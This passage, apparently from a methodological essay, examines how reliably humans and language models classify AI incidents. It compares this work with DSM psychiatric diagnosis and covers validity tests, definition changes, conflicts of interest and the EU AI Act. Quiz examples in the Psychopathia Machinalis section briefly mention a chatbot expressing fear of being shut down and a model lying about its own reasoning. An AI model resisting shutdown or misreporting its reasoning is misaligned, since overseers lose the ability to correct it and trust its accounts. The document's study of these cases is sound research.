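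Researchers commonly draw only tentative conclusions from an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional. They found that broken norms were the most common failure mode, with 398 incidents, but this count could change a lot if coders distinguished broken norms from rule-breaking differently. Confusing the two categories would not affect their broader conclusion, that most harms to children involved failures of deployment, governance or use rather than defects in the model, because neither category is a model defect.

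### The Psychopathia Machinalis quiz

In the pilot study for *Psychopathia Machinalis*, twelve colleagues who knew something about AI read 20 short descriptions of AI failures and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of three. Three of the twelve called themselves experts. On average, 83.8% of the group chose the most common answer, and one pair of experts had a kappa of 0.70.

The first figure should be compared with the score raters would get by guessing. There was no answer key, and the most popular option counted as correct, so guessing would score higher than the one-third expected with three options and a key. If all 12 raters guessed at random, the most popular option would get an average of 5.7 votes, for a score of about 48%. If one option was obviously wrong and everyone guessed between the other two, the score would be about 61%.

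Some descriptions also hinted at the answer:

| Incident | Words in the description | Words in the matching option |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA chatbot talks about being turned off | "expressing fear of deletion" | "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted" |
| A model justifies answers it has already chosen | "lies about its own reasoning" | "Lies about its own reasoning process" |
| Bing's chatbot switches between names | "a fragmented sense of self" | "Inconsistent or fragmented sense of identity" |

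A rater could get these right by matching words, without knowing anything about AI or the taxonomy.

Other questions may have had no good answer. For Grok's praise of Hitler, raters had to choose between an extreme reaction to a prompt, systematic pursuit of the opposite of its goals, and confident invention of false information. They could not choose "none of these", so agreement would show only that they thought the same option fit better than the other two.

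The kappa of 0.70 corrects for chance agreement, but it is based on only 20 questions. Its 95% interval is about 0.43 to 0.97, using the rough formula for the standard error. The paper reports the result for only one of the three possible pairs of experts. A better test would let raters choose from all 32 disorders and "none", and would use descriptions written by someone who had not seen the definitions.

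### Why the scores differ so much

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also used the MIT and EU categories, but on a much larger scale, labelling 2,285 incidents by cause, domain, subdomain and EU risk level. A language model proposed the labels, then two experts reviewed each incident and a third settled disagreements. The reported kappa is 0.74.

This procedure can inflate agreement. Suppose two experts working from scratch would agree on 60% of incidents. If both accept the model's label for the same half of the incidents, they will agree on 80% overall. The single kappa also covers several different decisions, so a reader can't tell whether the experts agreed well on all the labels or only on the easy ones.

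| Study | Raters | Cases | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Two reviewers | 10 incidents | Severity of ten harms | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| MIT | Same two | Same 10 | Four EU risk levels | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two team members | 150 incidents | Failure modes | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Same two | Same 150 | Harm categories | Alpha 0.73 |
| *Psychopathia Machinalis* | One pair of experts | 20 descriptions | Three options each | Kappa 0.70 |
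| Zhang and colleagues | Two experts per incident, after a model | 2,285 incidents | MIT and EU categories | Kappa 0.74 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Company engineers | 31 incidents | Four root causes | Kappa 0.89 |
| Allaham and colleagues | Two authors | 1,060 single effects | 31 categories | Alpha 0.97 |
| Bajaj | Author and one engineer | 20 incidents | Six classes | Kappa 1.00 |

The number of categories doesn't explain the differences in agreement, since one of the best scores comes from the longest list. The knowledge raters shared before they started seems to matter more. In the three studies with the highest scores, at least one rater had helped to write the definitions or the raters had detailed internal records. The cases in these studies were often clearer too. Raters have much less to decide when they classify a sentence about one effect or a description that names the cause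 than when they classify several news stories that contradict each other.

In all of these studies, raters judged essentially the same evidence, so none of them shows how far agreement would fall if each rater had to find their own news reports.

### AI models as raters

MIT tested eight language models on its ten incidents and compared their labels with the answers the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. On severity, cause and domain, several models matched these answers at least as often as the reviewers had matched each other. On subdomain, the models that fell short of the reviewers' rate did so by about one incident. MIT concludes that models can approach the reliability of experts.

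That comparison favours the models. Suppose two experts each choose the right one of two labels 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will agree on 68% of incidents. If they then correct all their mistakes through discussion, a model that is right 75% of the time will agree with their consensus on 75% of incidents, which is above the human baseline of 68% even though the model is less accurate than either expert.

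Tirupathi and colleagues had three experts judge, among other things, whether a system had correctly decided that a text supported or contradicted a risk. Agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.52 among the experts but 0.70 between GPT-4o and the experts' majority answer. A majority vote removes some of the experts' individual mistakes, so GPT-4o was not necessarily a better judge than they were. A fairer test would compare the model with one expert at a time, and compare each expert with a consensus reached by other people.

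#### Self-consistency

MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same rating 94% of the time on average across the five taxonomies. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%.

Repeating a question to a model is a bit like asking one psychiatrist to rate the same recording twice. It can reveal unstable answers, but a model that misunderstands a category may make the same mistake every time. An inconsistent model can also perform well. Haiku was the least consistent model overall, but it was one of the three that most clearly beat the human baseline on harm severity.

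#### Prompts revised on the test cases

The models did worst on the EU risk level. MIT asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the human consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

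However, the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. A clarification might fix a general misunderstanding, or it might only lead the model to the right answer on those ten. Trying several versions makes this worse, because the best one will tend to look better than it is. Suppose six versions each produce the right label 60% of the time. If their results were independent, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one got eight or more of the ten incidents right. Results on the same incidents would be correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but the bias would remain.

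MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some human-labelled incidents to check the revised instructions. Bajaj's keyword classifier matched 49 of the 50 labels, but it too was tested on the incidents used to develop it. Bajaj therefore describes the result as a check on consistency, not as evidence that the classifier would work on new cases.

#### Errors that models share

Four of the eight models scored below zero on the EU risk level, meaning they agreed with the human consensus less than expected by chance. These models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some of this could be bad luck, because there were only ten incidents. But the clarifications reduced the errors, so the models had probably misunderstood some of the same instructions.

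Shared errors make agreement between models hard to interpret. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority answer will be right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on everything and still be right only 80% of the time.

A team that asks people to check only the cases on which models disagree would miss errors that the models share. It should also have people label a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, without seeing the models' answers.

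### Were causes harder than harms?

Jiao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because the same coders labelled harms and failure modes for the same incidents. The agreement scores were 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes, which suggests that failure modes were slightly harder to label consistently. But with 150 incidents, each score probably has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

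Causes can be easy to agree on when raters have good evidence, as Microsoft's engineers did, but public reports often lack it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that reports of crashes involving the same model of self-driving car often contain no technical details that distinguish one crash from another. A rater can still record that a cyclist was injured, but can only guess whether the cameras or the braking software failed.

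Some causes are also much easier to label than others. Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of language models against their experts' labels:

| Label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Timing (before or after deployment) | 91–94% |
| Intent | 71–79% |
| Entity (human or AI) | 65–82% |
| EU risk level | 50–54% |

A model that always chose "after deployment" would probably do almost as well on timing, so the timing result is less impressive than it looks. The models' F1 scores for timing were only 0.32 to 0.58, which suggests they often missed the few cases that were not "after deployment". Intent and entity required more judgement, just as human coders needed more judgement to distinguish improper use from malicious use.

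MIT describes cause as the easiest of its five taxonomies for models because every model comfortably beat the human baseline. The models may have been good at identifying causes, or the baseline may have been low because the two reviewers often disagreed about causes.

Human reviewers agreed least on the severity of harm, and models did worst on the EU risk level, both in the MIT pilot and in RiskNet. Neither label describes a cause in the usual sense. Rating severity means turning a vague description into a number. The EU risk level depends on legal definitions and the system's purpose, so a rater may understand exactly what happened and still choose the wrong level.

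Subdomains were also difficult for models without special training. In RiskNet, their F1 was 0.07 to 0.10 for subdomains, compared with about 0.6 for the seven domains. Training on the experts' labels raised the subdomain score to 0.56–0.58. The models may have needed examples to learn distinctions that the instructions didn't explain. If so, new human raters might need the same examples in their codebook.

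A team could test whether causes are inherently harder to classify than harms by having the same raters classify the same incidents twice, first with only news reports and later with the company's own investigation. If agreement on causes rose sharply the second time while agreement on harms barely changed, the main problem would be missing evidence, which better definitions of the causes would do little to fix.

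## Testing validity and revising the categories

People can easily agree that insects, birds and bats belong in the category "winged", but sharing wings doesn't make them close relatives, because each group evolved wings separately. In *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, Hyman (2010) warns that psychiatrists risk similar mistakes while they can classify disorders only by their symptoms.

The background section's category "chatbot error" has the same weakness, because raters could apply it consistently to errors that need different repairs.

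Once raters agree, a team should check whether it can use the label to predict something that isn't in the definition. If the team defines a "persistent failure" as one that appears in three successive versions of a model, it will find that persistent failures last longer than others, but only because it defined them that way.

### Robins and Guze's five tests

Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed five ways to test a diagnosis:

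1. **Clinical description:** patients have a recognisable pattern of symptoms, and perhaps a typical age or trigger.
2. **Laboratory studies:** physical or psychological tests find something that the patients share.
3. **Separation from other disorders:** clinicians can exclude people with similar illnesses.
4. **Follow-up:** patients keep the same diagnosis and have similar outcomes.
5. **Family studies:** patients' relatives have the disorder more often than other people do.

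Robins and Guze tried their method on schizophrenia and found that patients who recovered had different family histories from those who did not. They concluded that the patients who recovered had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia. DSM-III later gave the two groups separate diagnoses.

Schizophrenia has been a fairly stable diagnosis on follow-up. *A Follow-up and Family Study of Schizophrenia* (Guze, Cloninger and colleagues, 1983) assessed 500 patients at a clinic and examined them again later without using the first diagnosis. The criteria for schizophrenia identified patients with "a high degree of diagnostic consistency over many years".

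The family results also look good at first. According to Hyman, about 1% of people have schizophrenia, compared with about 9% of those who have a brother or sister with it. Close relatives of people with depression have two to five times the usual risk of depression.

Robins and Guze took a disorder's tendency to run in families as strong evidence that it is a distinct illness. However, patients' relatives also have higher rates of other disorders, and *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* objects that a family pattern fits continuous variation equally well. Height, for example, runs in families, but no natural boundary separates tall people from everyone else.

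Laboratory tests have been the biggest disappointment. In *Alternative futures for the DSM revision process*, Kendler and First (2010) reported that no laboratory marker had proved useful for making any DSM diagnosis, although Alzheimer's disease has since become an exception. They also counted frequent comorbidity, and drugs that work for many diagnoses, as evidence against the categories.

Robins and Guze expected the five kinds of evidence to converge on the same boundaries. Aftab explains in *You Aren't In The DSM* that by the 1990s they plainly had not. Studies of relatives suggested that schizophrenia was a broad spectrum of conditions, while studies of patients' outcomes suggested a narrower illness. More data could not settle which boundary to use, because the answer depended on whether someone wanted to find genes or predict recovery.

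### Equivalent tests for AI categories

All five tests have an AI version, but each has gaps.

| Test | AI version | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Check whether cases share features that the definition leaves out, such as very long conversations | Dangers with no real cases yet |
| Laboratory findings | Look for a shared pattern inside the models or in their logs | Incidents known only from news reports |
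| Separation | Score many cases on two neighbouring categories and see whether few fall in between | Categories with few cases |
| Course over time | Rerun the same prompts on later versions and see whether the failure returns | Products that the company has withdrawn |
| Family pattern | Compare models that share a base model or training data | Models whose makers keep their origins secret |

The persona features behind emergent misalignment are a promising laboratory finding, but most AI categories have no comparable evidence. Engineers have an advantage over geneticists on the family test. Geneticists must infer the effect of genes from twins and relatives, while an engineer can train two models that differ in only one set of data and see which fails.

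None of these tests works well for risks that come from institutions, such as competition between developers. Historical cases may be the best evidence available.

#### Testing which fix works

Response to treatment was not on Robins and Guze's list, but Kendler later added it. It is probably the most useful test for engineers.

In a hypothetical experiment, 80 chatbots give false answers. Raters find that 40 invent sources and the other 40 repeat false claims from web pages. Engineers make two copies of each chatbot, then give one copy a tool that checks citations and restrict the other to reliable websites.

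| Category | Chatbots | Repaired by citation checks | Repaired by restricting websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents sources | 40 | 34 | 8 |
| Repeats false web pages | 40 | 6 | 30 |

Adding citation checks to every chatbot would repair 40 of the 80, and restricting websites for all of them would repair 38. Choosing each chatbot's fix by its label would repair 34 + 30 = 64, which is 24 more than the better of those two options. If each fix had worked equally well in both groups, the engineers could have merged the categories when choosing a fix, even if raters could tell them apart perfectly.

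When doctors compare two drugs, the patients who got one of them may have been sicker to begin with. The engineers avoid that problem by testing both fixes on the same chatbots, but they should still confirm the result on chatbots they did not use to develop the categories.

### Reification

Reification is the mistake of treating a working label as something discovered. Hyman saw its effects as director of the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001. Most researchers knew that the DSM's categories were provisional, but grant reviewers almost always required DSM criteria, and journal editors generally did too. Hyman calls the result an "unintended epistemic prison".

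Genetic research suffered in particular. Many groups had only enough funding to collect the information needed for a DSM diagnosis. When their studies found nothing, they had little other data for regrouping the patients. Hyman acknowledges that the genetic methods of the 1990s were inadequate anyway, so better categories might not have helped.

Reification also hindered drug trials. Existing drugs reduce the hallucinations and delusions of schizophrenia, but many patients remain disabled by problems with memory and control of their thoughts, which DSM-IV did not list among the criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration treated the manual as the consensus of the field and held that it could not on its own recognise these problems as a target for treatment. Officials, academics and drug companies needed a series of special meetings to find a way around this.

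Funders of AI research could repeat the mistake by requiring every applicant to choose one subdomain from the MIT AI Risk Repository. For example, a project on why chatbots behave worse late in long conversations could involve false information, abuse and unsafe advice, so it would fit no single subdomain.

Teams should store the full conversation, the model version and the model's instructions with each label so that cases can be regrouped. Funders should also let applicants define their own cases if they explain why the standard categories don't suit their question.

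### Practical kinds

In Psychiatric Times' *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Ronald Pies and Mark Ruffalo describe psychiatric diagnoses as practical kinds, an idea they borrow from the psychologist Peter Zachar. Practical kinds are lasting patterns that people can recognise, though some are easier to agree on and better supported by evidence than others. Pies and Ruffalo accept that diagnoses are not natural kinds, which are categories like gold that exist whatever people think about them.

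Pies and Ruffalo's best comparison is with migraine. Neurologists have no laboratory test for it and don't fully understand what causes it, but nobody tells patients their migraines are fictional. Pies and Ruffalo also point to evidence that a diagnosis of schizophrenia helps predict how patients will be doing 13 years later.

The argument works for schizophrenia because that evidence exists. It is a much weaker defence of a whole manual, since anyone can call a category practical without showing that it has helped someone. "Spam" is a good practical kind for email users. No natural boundary separates it from unwanted newsletters, but an engineer can measure how much time a filter saves and how many wanted messages it loses. People who defend an AI category as practical should be able to name a similar measurement.

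### The 2026 criticism of the planned DSM

In *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ruffalo and Nassir Ghaemi complain that the committee planning the next DSM wants to add biomarkers and social context without first asking whether the diagnoses are real.

By Ghaemi and Ruffalo's count, researchers in the 1970s had identified 14 valid diagnoses, but DSM-III listed 292. They call the other 278 invalid and say that the manual's leaders created them "out of thin air". Calling them all invalid goes too far, because an untested diagnosis may still turn out to be valid. The total is also uncertain, since Aftab cites a count of 228 for the same edition. But Ghaemi and Ruffalo are right that later editions kept most of the categories, although the makers of DSM-III had hoped that clear definitions would let later researchers correct them.

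The two critics suggest three alternatives:

- Ruffalo would rank diagnoses by the strength of their evidence and encourage clinicians to use the best-supported ones.
- Ghaemi, who works for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, would replace the DSM with research criteria based on symptoms, genetics, course of illness and biological markers.
- Psychiatrists could abolish the DSM, rely on textbooks and research, and use the World Health Organization's codes for billing.

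The committee considered validity. Oquendo and colleagues call it a legitimate concern but conclude that no solution is ready to adopt and that clinicians need something to work with in the meantime.

In a March article in Psychiatric Times, Aftab makes a more modest proposal that the committee could adopt soon. The manual would summarise, for each diagnosis, how well clinicians agree on it, how stable it is and what it predicts. At present, a reader could easily assume that disruptive mood dysregulation disorder has as much support as schizophrenia. Aftab's proposal seems the best of those made, because it would correct that impression without removing any diagnosis that patients need for treatment.

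An AI taxonomy could do the same by adding columns for agreement, recurrence in later models and response to fixes. Most entries would probably read "not tested" at first, but that would still help a regulator decide how much to rely on each category.

### Editions, continuous updates and regular additions

Since 1980, the American Psychiatric Association has published major revisions of the DSM 7 to 19 years apart. Long gaps let researchers in different places use the same definitions for years, but changing those definitions interrupts many statistical trends at once. *Cerebellar Contributions to Cerebral Connectivity in Severe Mental Illness* notes that two studies of the same disorder, 20 years apart, may have examined substantially different groups of people.

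The Association already accepts proposals for smaller changes at any time. *Iterative Revision of the DSM* (Appelbaum, Leibenluft and Kendler, 2021) describes the first three years of this system, when the committee received 29 proposals and returned 17 with requests for more data. Only one of the 29 produced a new diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder, and the process took more than two and a half years.

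Appelbaum and colleagues also wonder whether any group of researchers would gather the evidence needed to delete an outdated category. People who study a disorder have a reason to propose it, but few build a career on removing one. An AI team that relies on outside proposals should therefore schedule its own review of categories that nobody uses.

The 2026 plan would make the DSM a mainly online document, probably updated once a year. In Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM?* (2026), Nitin Gogtay, a vice chair of the committee, says that many clinicians kept using the printed DSM after the digital one had changed. More frequent updates could make this worse, and two clinicians in the same hospital might disagree about a patient only because one of them was using an outdated printed copy.

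Small updates also can't repair a classification whose basic approach is wrong. *DSM Issues* calls this the "box canyon problem", after a canyon with no easy way out. Kendler and First argue that replacing a system completely requires both dissatisfaction with it and a clearly better alternative. DSM-III had such an alternative in explicit criteria, which researchers around the world were already using. An AI team with a radical new taxonomy could build similar support by running it alongside the old one for a year.

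The MIT AI Risk Repository grows in a different way. Its team regularly searches for new frameworks and adds their risks to the collection. MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) gives the history:

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Risk categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | About 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | About 600 |
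| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | About 200 |

The total more than doubled in 16 months. It depends on which documents the team found and how finely those documents divided the risks, so the increase does not mean that AI became twice as dangerous. For example, nine frameworks added about 600 categories in April 2025, while another nine added only about 200 in December.

The mix of risks can shift for the same reason. Version 4 added a paper on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, which alone might raise the share of physical dangers. A researcher who wants to study trends should group the entries by their source's publication year. Even then, the researcher would be measuring trends in what people write about rather than in what happens.

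### How a new definition creates a false rise

Changes in definition have had large effects in psychiatry. DSM-IV's developers expected its new autism criteria to raise the number of diagnoses modestly. Aftab reports that the rate instead rose more than 16-fold in a decade, from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 150. The criteria may not explain the whole increase, since parents and teachers also became more aware of autism.

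Schizophrenia diagnoses, by contrast, fell in the United States after DSM-III required six months of illness. This excluded the short episodes that American psychiatrists had been counting and British psychiatrists had not. Hyman writes that the difference in rates between the two countries then "melted away". Some of the excluded patients were diagnosed with bipolar disorder, for which lithium works, so the new definition probably helped them. But anyone who took the American figures as a trend in the illness itself would have thought that schizophrenia was disappearing.

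The same thing could easily happen to an AI incident database. Suppose its editors define "physical injury" as an incident in which an AI system hurt someone and count 100 cases in 2026. In January 2027 they broaden the category to include near misses. They count 150 cases that year, and a newspaper reports that AI injuries have risen by half.

The editors then reread the reports and find that, of the 150 cases in 2027, 90 were injuries and 60 were near misses. They also find 70 near misses from 2026 that the old definition had left out.

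| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published counts | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Old definition in both years | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| New definition in both years | 170 | 150 | −12% |

Injuries and near misses both fell, so the whole rise came from the new definition. The editors could find this out and calculate the last row only because they had kept the 2026 reports of near misses, which didn't fit the old definition.

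If rereading every report would take too long, the editors could apply the old definition to a random 50 of the 150 cases from 2027. If 30 of the 50 qualified, they would estimate 90 injuries, with a 95% interval from roughly 73 to 107. That estimate would be precise enough to show that injuries had not risen by 50%, but not to show whether they had fallen.

#### Mapping old codes to new ones

A table that links old codes to new ones protects a trend when categories split or merge. The AI Incident Database asks for some of what this requires in its policy on new taxonomies, which calls for a unique identifier for every category and prefers taxonomies that people can map to others. A table for the 2027 revision might look like this:

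| Old code | New code | How to compare the years |
|---|---|---|
| INJ-1: physical injury | INJ-2: person hurt | Compare directly |
| None | NEAR-1: near miss | Start a new trend in 2027 |
| PRIV-1: loss of privacy | PRIV-2: leaked data; PRIV-3: surveillance | Combine the new codes |
| HATE-1: hate speech; HAR-1: harassment | ABUSE-1: abusive output | Combine the old codes |

This version gives near misses their own code, so injury counts stay comparable with those from earlier versions. When analysts combine two codes, they should count each incident once, even if it has both codes.

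Editors should never give an old code a new meaning, because a researcher who downloads the data may not notice the change. The mapping can't help when the definition of a single category changes. If the editors changed "person hurt" to include psychological harm, for example, they couldn't use the mapping to find which old cases now qualified, and would have to label a sample under both definitions.

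For most incident databases, one revision a year is probably a good compromise. Editors can correct unclear wording at any time if the correction doesn't change which cases qualify, and save other changes for the annual revision. They should also keep a dated copy of each version so that researchers can say which one they used.

### Who decides

Experts on a disorder often stand to gain from how it is defined. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias? (2012)* reports that nearly 70% of the DSM-5 task force had financial ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition. Pfizer and Lilly each had ties to five of the 12 members of the mood disorders group, according to *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*. Both companies sold drugs for depression or bipolar disorder.

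The Association had introduced a disclosure policy for DSM-5, but *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that it did not reduce the number of conflicts of interest. The problem continued with the 2022 text revision. *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (Davis, Diianni and colleagues) used a federal database of payments to examine the revision's contributors, and found that 60% of 92 physicians had received money from industry.

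These payments don't prove that anyone changed a diagnosis to please a company. In The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual’s revision had pharma funding*, a spokesperson for the Association says the revision left out any content connecting a diagnosis to a therapy. That only partly addresses the concern, because a company can profit from a broader diagnosis even if the manual never mentions its drug.

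Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, thinks industry funding is a smaller problem than experts' interest in particular diagnoses. In MDedge's *DSM-5-TR Panel Members Received $14M in Undisclosed Industry Funding*, he says that experts with an intense interest in a diagnosis will always favour expanding it.

Both problems could affect AI taxonomies. A company whose chatbot often flatters users would benefit from a narrow definition of "manipulation". A charity that raises money to fight manipulation, or a researcher who has spent five years studying it, might prefer a broad one. All of them may have useful evidence, so a team should hear from them and disclose their interests. But people without a stake in the result should choose the final wording and thresholds.

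#### Voting on a diagnosis

Some disputes are partly about values. In 1973 the Association's Board of Trustees removed homosexuality from the DSM. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) describes how the decision followed a comparison of theories that treated homosexuality as a disorder with theories that treated it as normal. Opponents then demanded a vote of the whole membership. APA Foundation's *APA official ballot for amendments referendum* gives the result as 5,854 votes for the Board's decision and 3,810 against, with 367 abstentions.

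The Board was right to remove homosexuality from the DSM, but the vote became a lasting embarrassment for psychiatry. *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM*, in Psychiatric News, recounts that psychiatry's opponents argued for decades afterwards that a profession that could decide what counts as an illness by majority vote was not a science.

Research, rather than a vote, has to establish whether gay people are unusually distressed and, if so, why. But evidence alone can't settle whether to call a difference between people a disorder, so someone has to decide. The American Psychiatric Association's Board still approves changes to the DSM, after experts have reviewed the evidence and the public has commented.

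An AI team will face similar disputes, for instance over whether a chatbot's one-sided political answers count as harm. The team should publish what it knows about how often such answers occur and how much they influence users, and separately explain why it did or didn't count them as harm. Someone who disagrees with the decision could then still use the evidence.

### Categories fixed in law

A label becomes harder to change once money or legal duties depend on it. When the American Psychiatric Association removed Rett syndrome from the DSM, some insurers stopped paying for psychiatric treatment. Kendler and First warn that replacing the whole system would force clinicians to learn new procedures and would disrupt long-running data sets.

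The EU AI Act fixes its risk levels in law. The bans on "unacceptable" uses have applied since February 2025. The high-risk level includes uses listed in an annex, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission must review that list every year and can add a use without a new law. The use must belong to an area the list already covers, such as employment or education, and be at least as risky as the uses already there. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the addition. Adding a new area requires new legislation.

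The dates when duties take effect can change even if the categories don't. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on the listed high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A hiring tool could therefore be high-risk under the Act before its maker had to meet most of the requirements.

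These changes matter to anyone who applies the Act's levels to incidents, which is already difficult for raters and models. If the Commission added tutoring chatbots to the high-risk list and a database applied the change only to new incidents, its count of "high-risk" incidents would jump that year, even if tutoring chatbots had become safer.

Editors can prevent this by recording what each system was for, its risk level at the time and the version of the law they used. A tutoring incident from 2026 would keep its original level, and a researcher could use the recorded purpose to work out its level under the new list.
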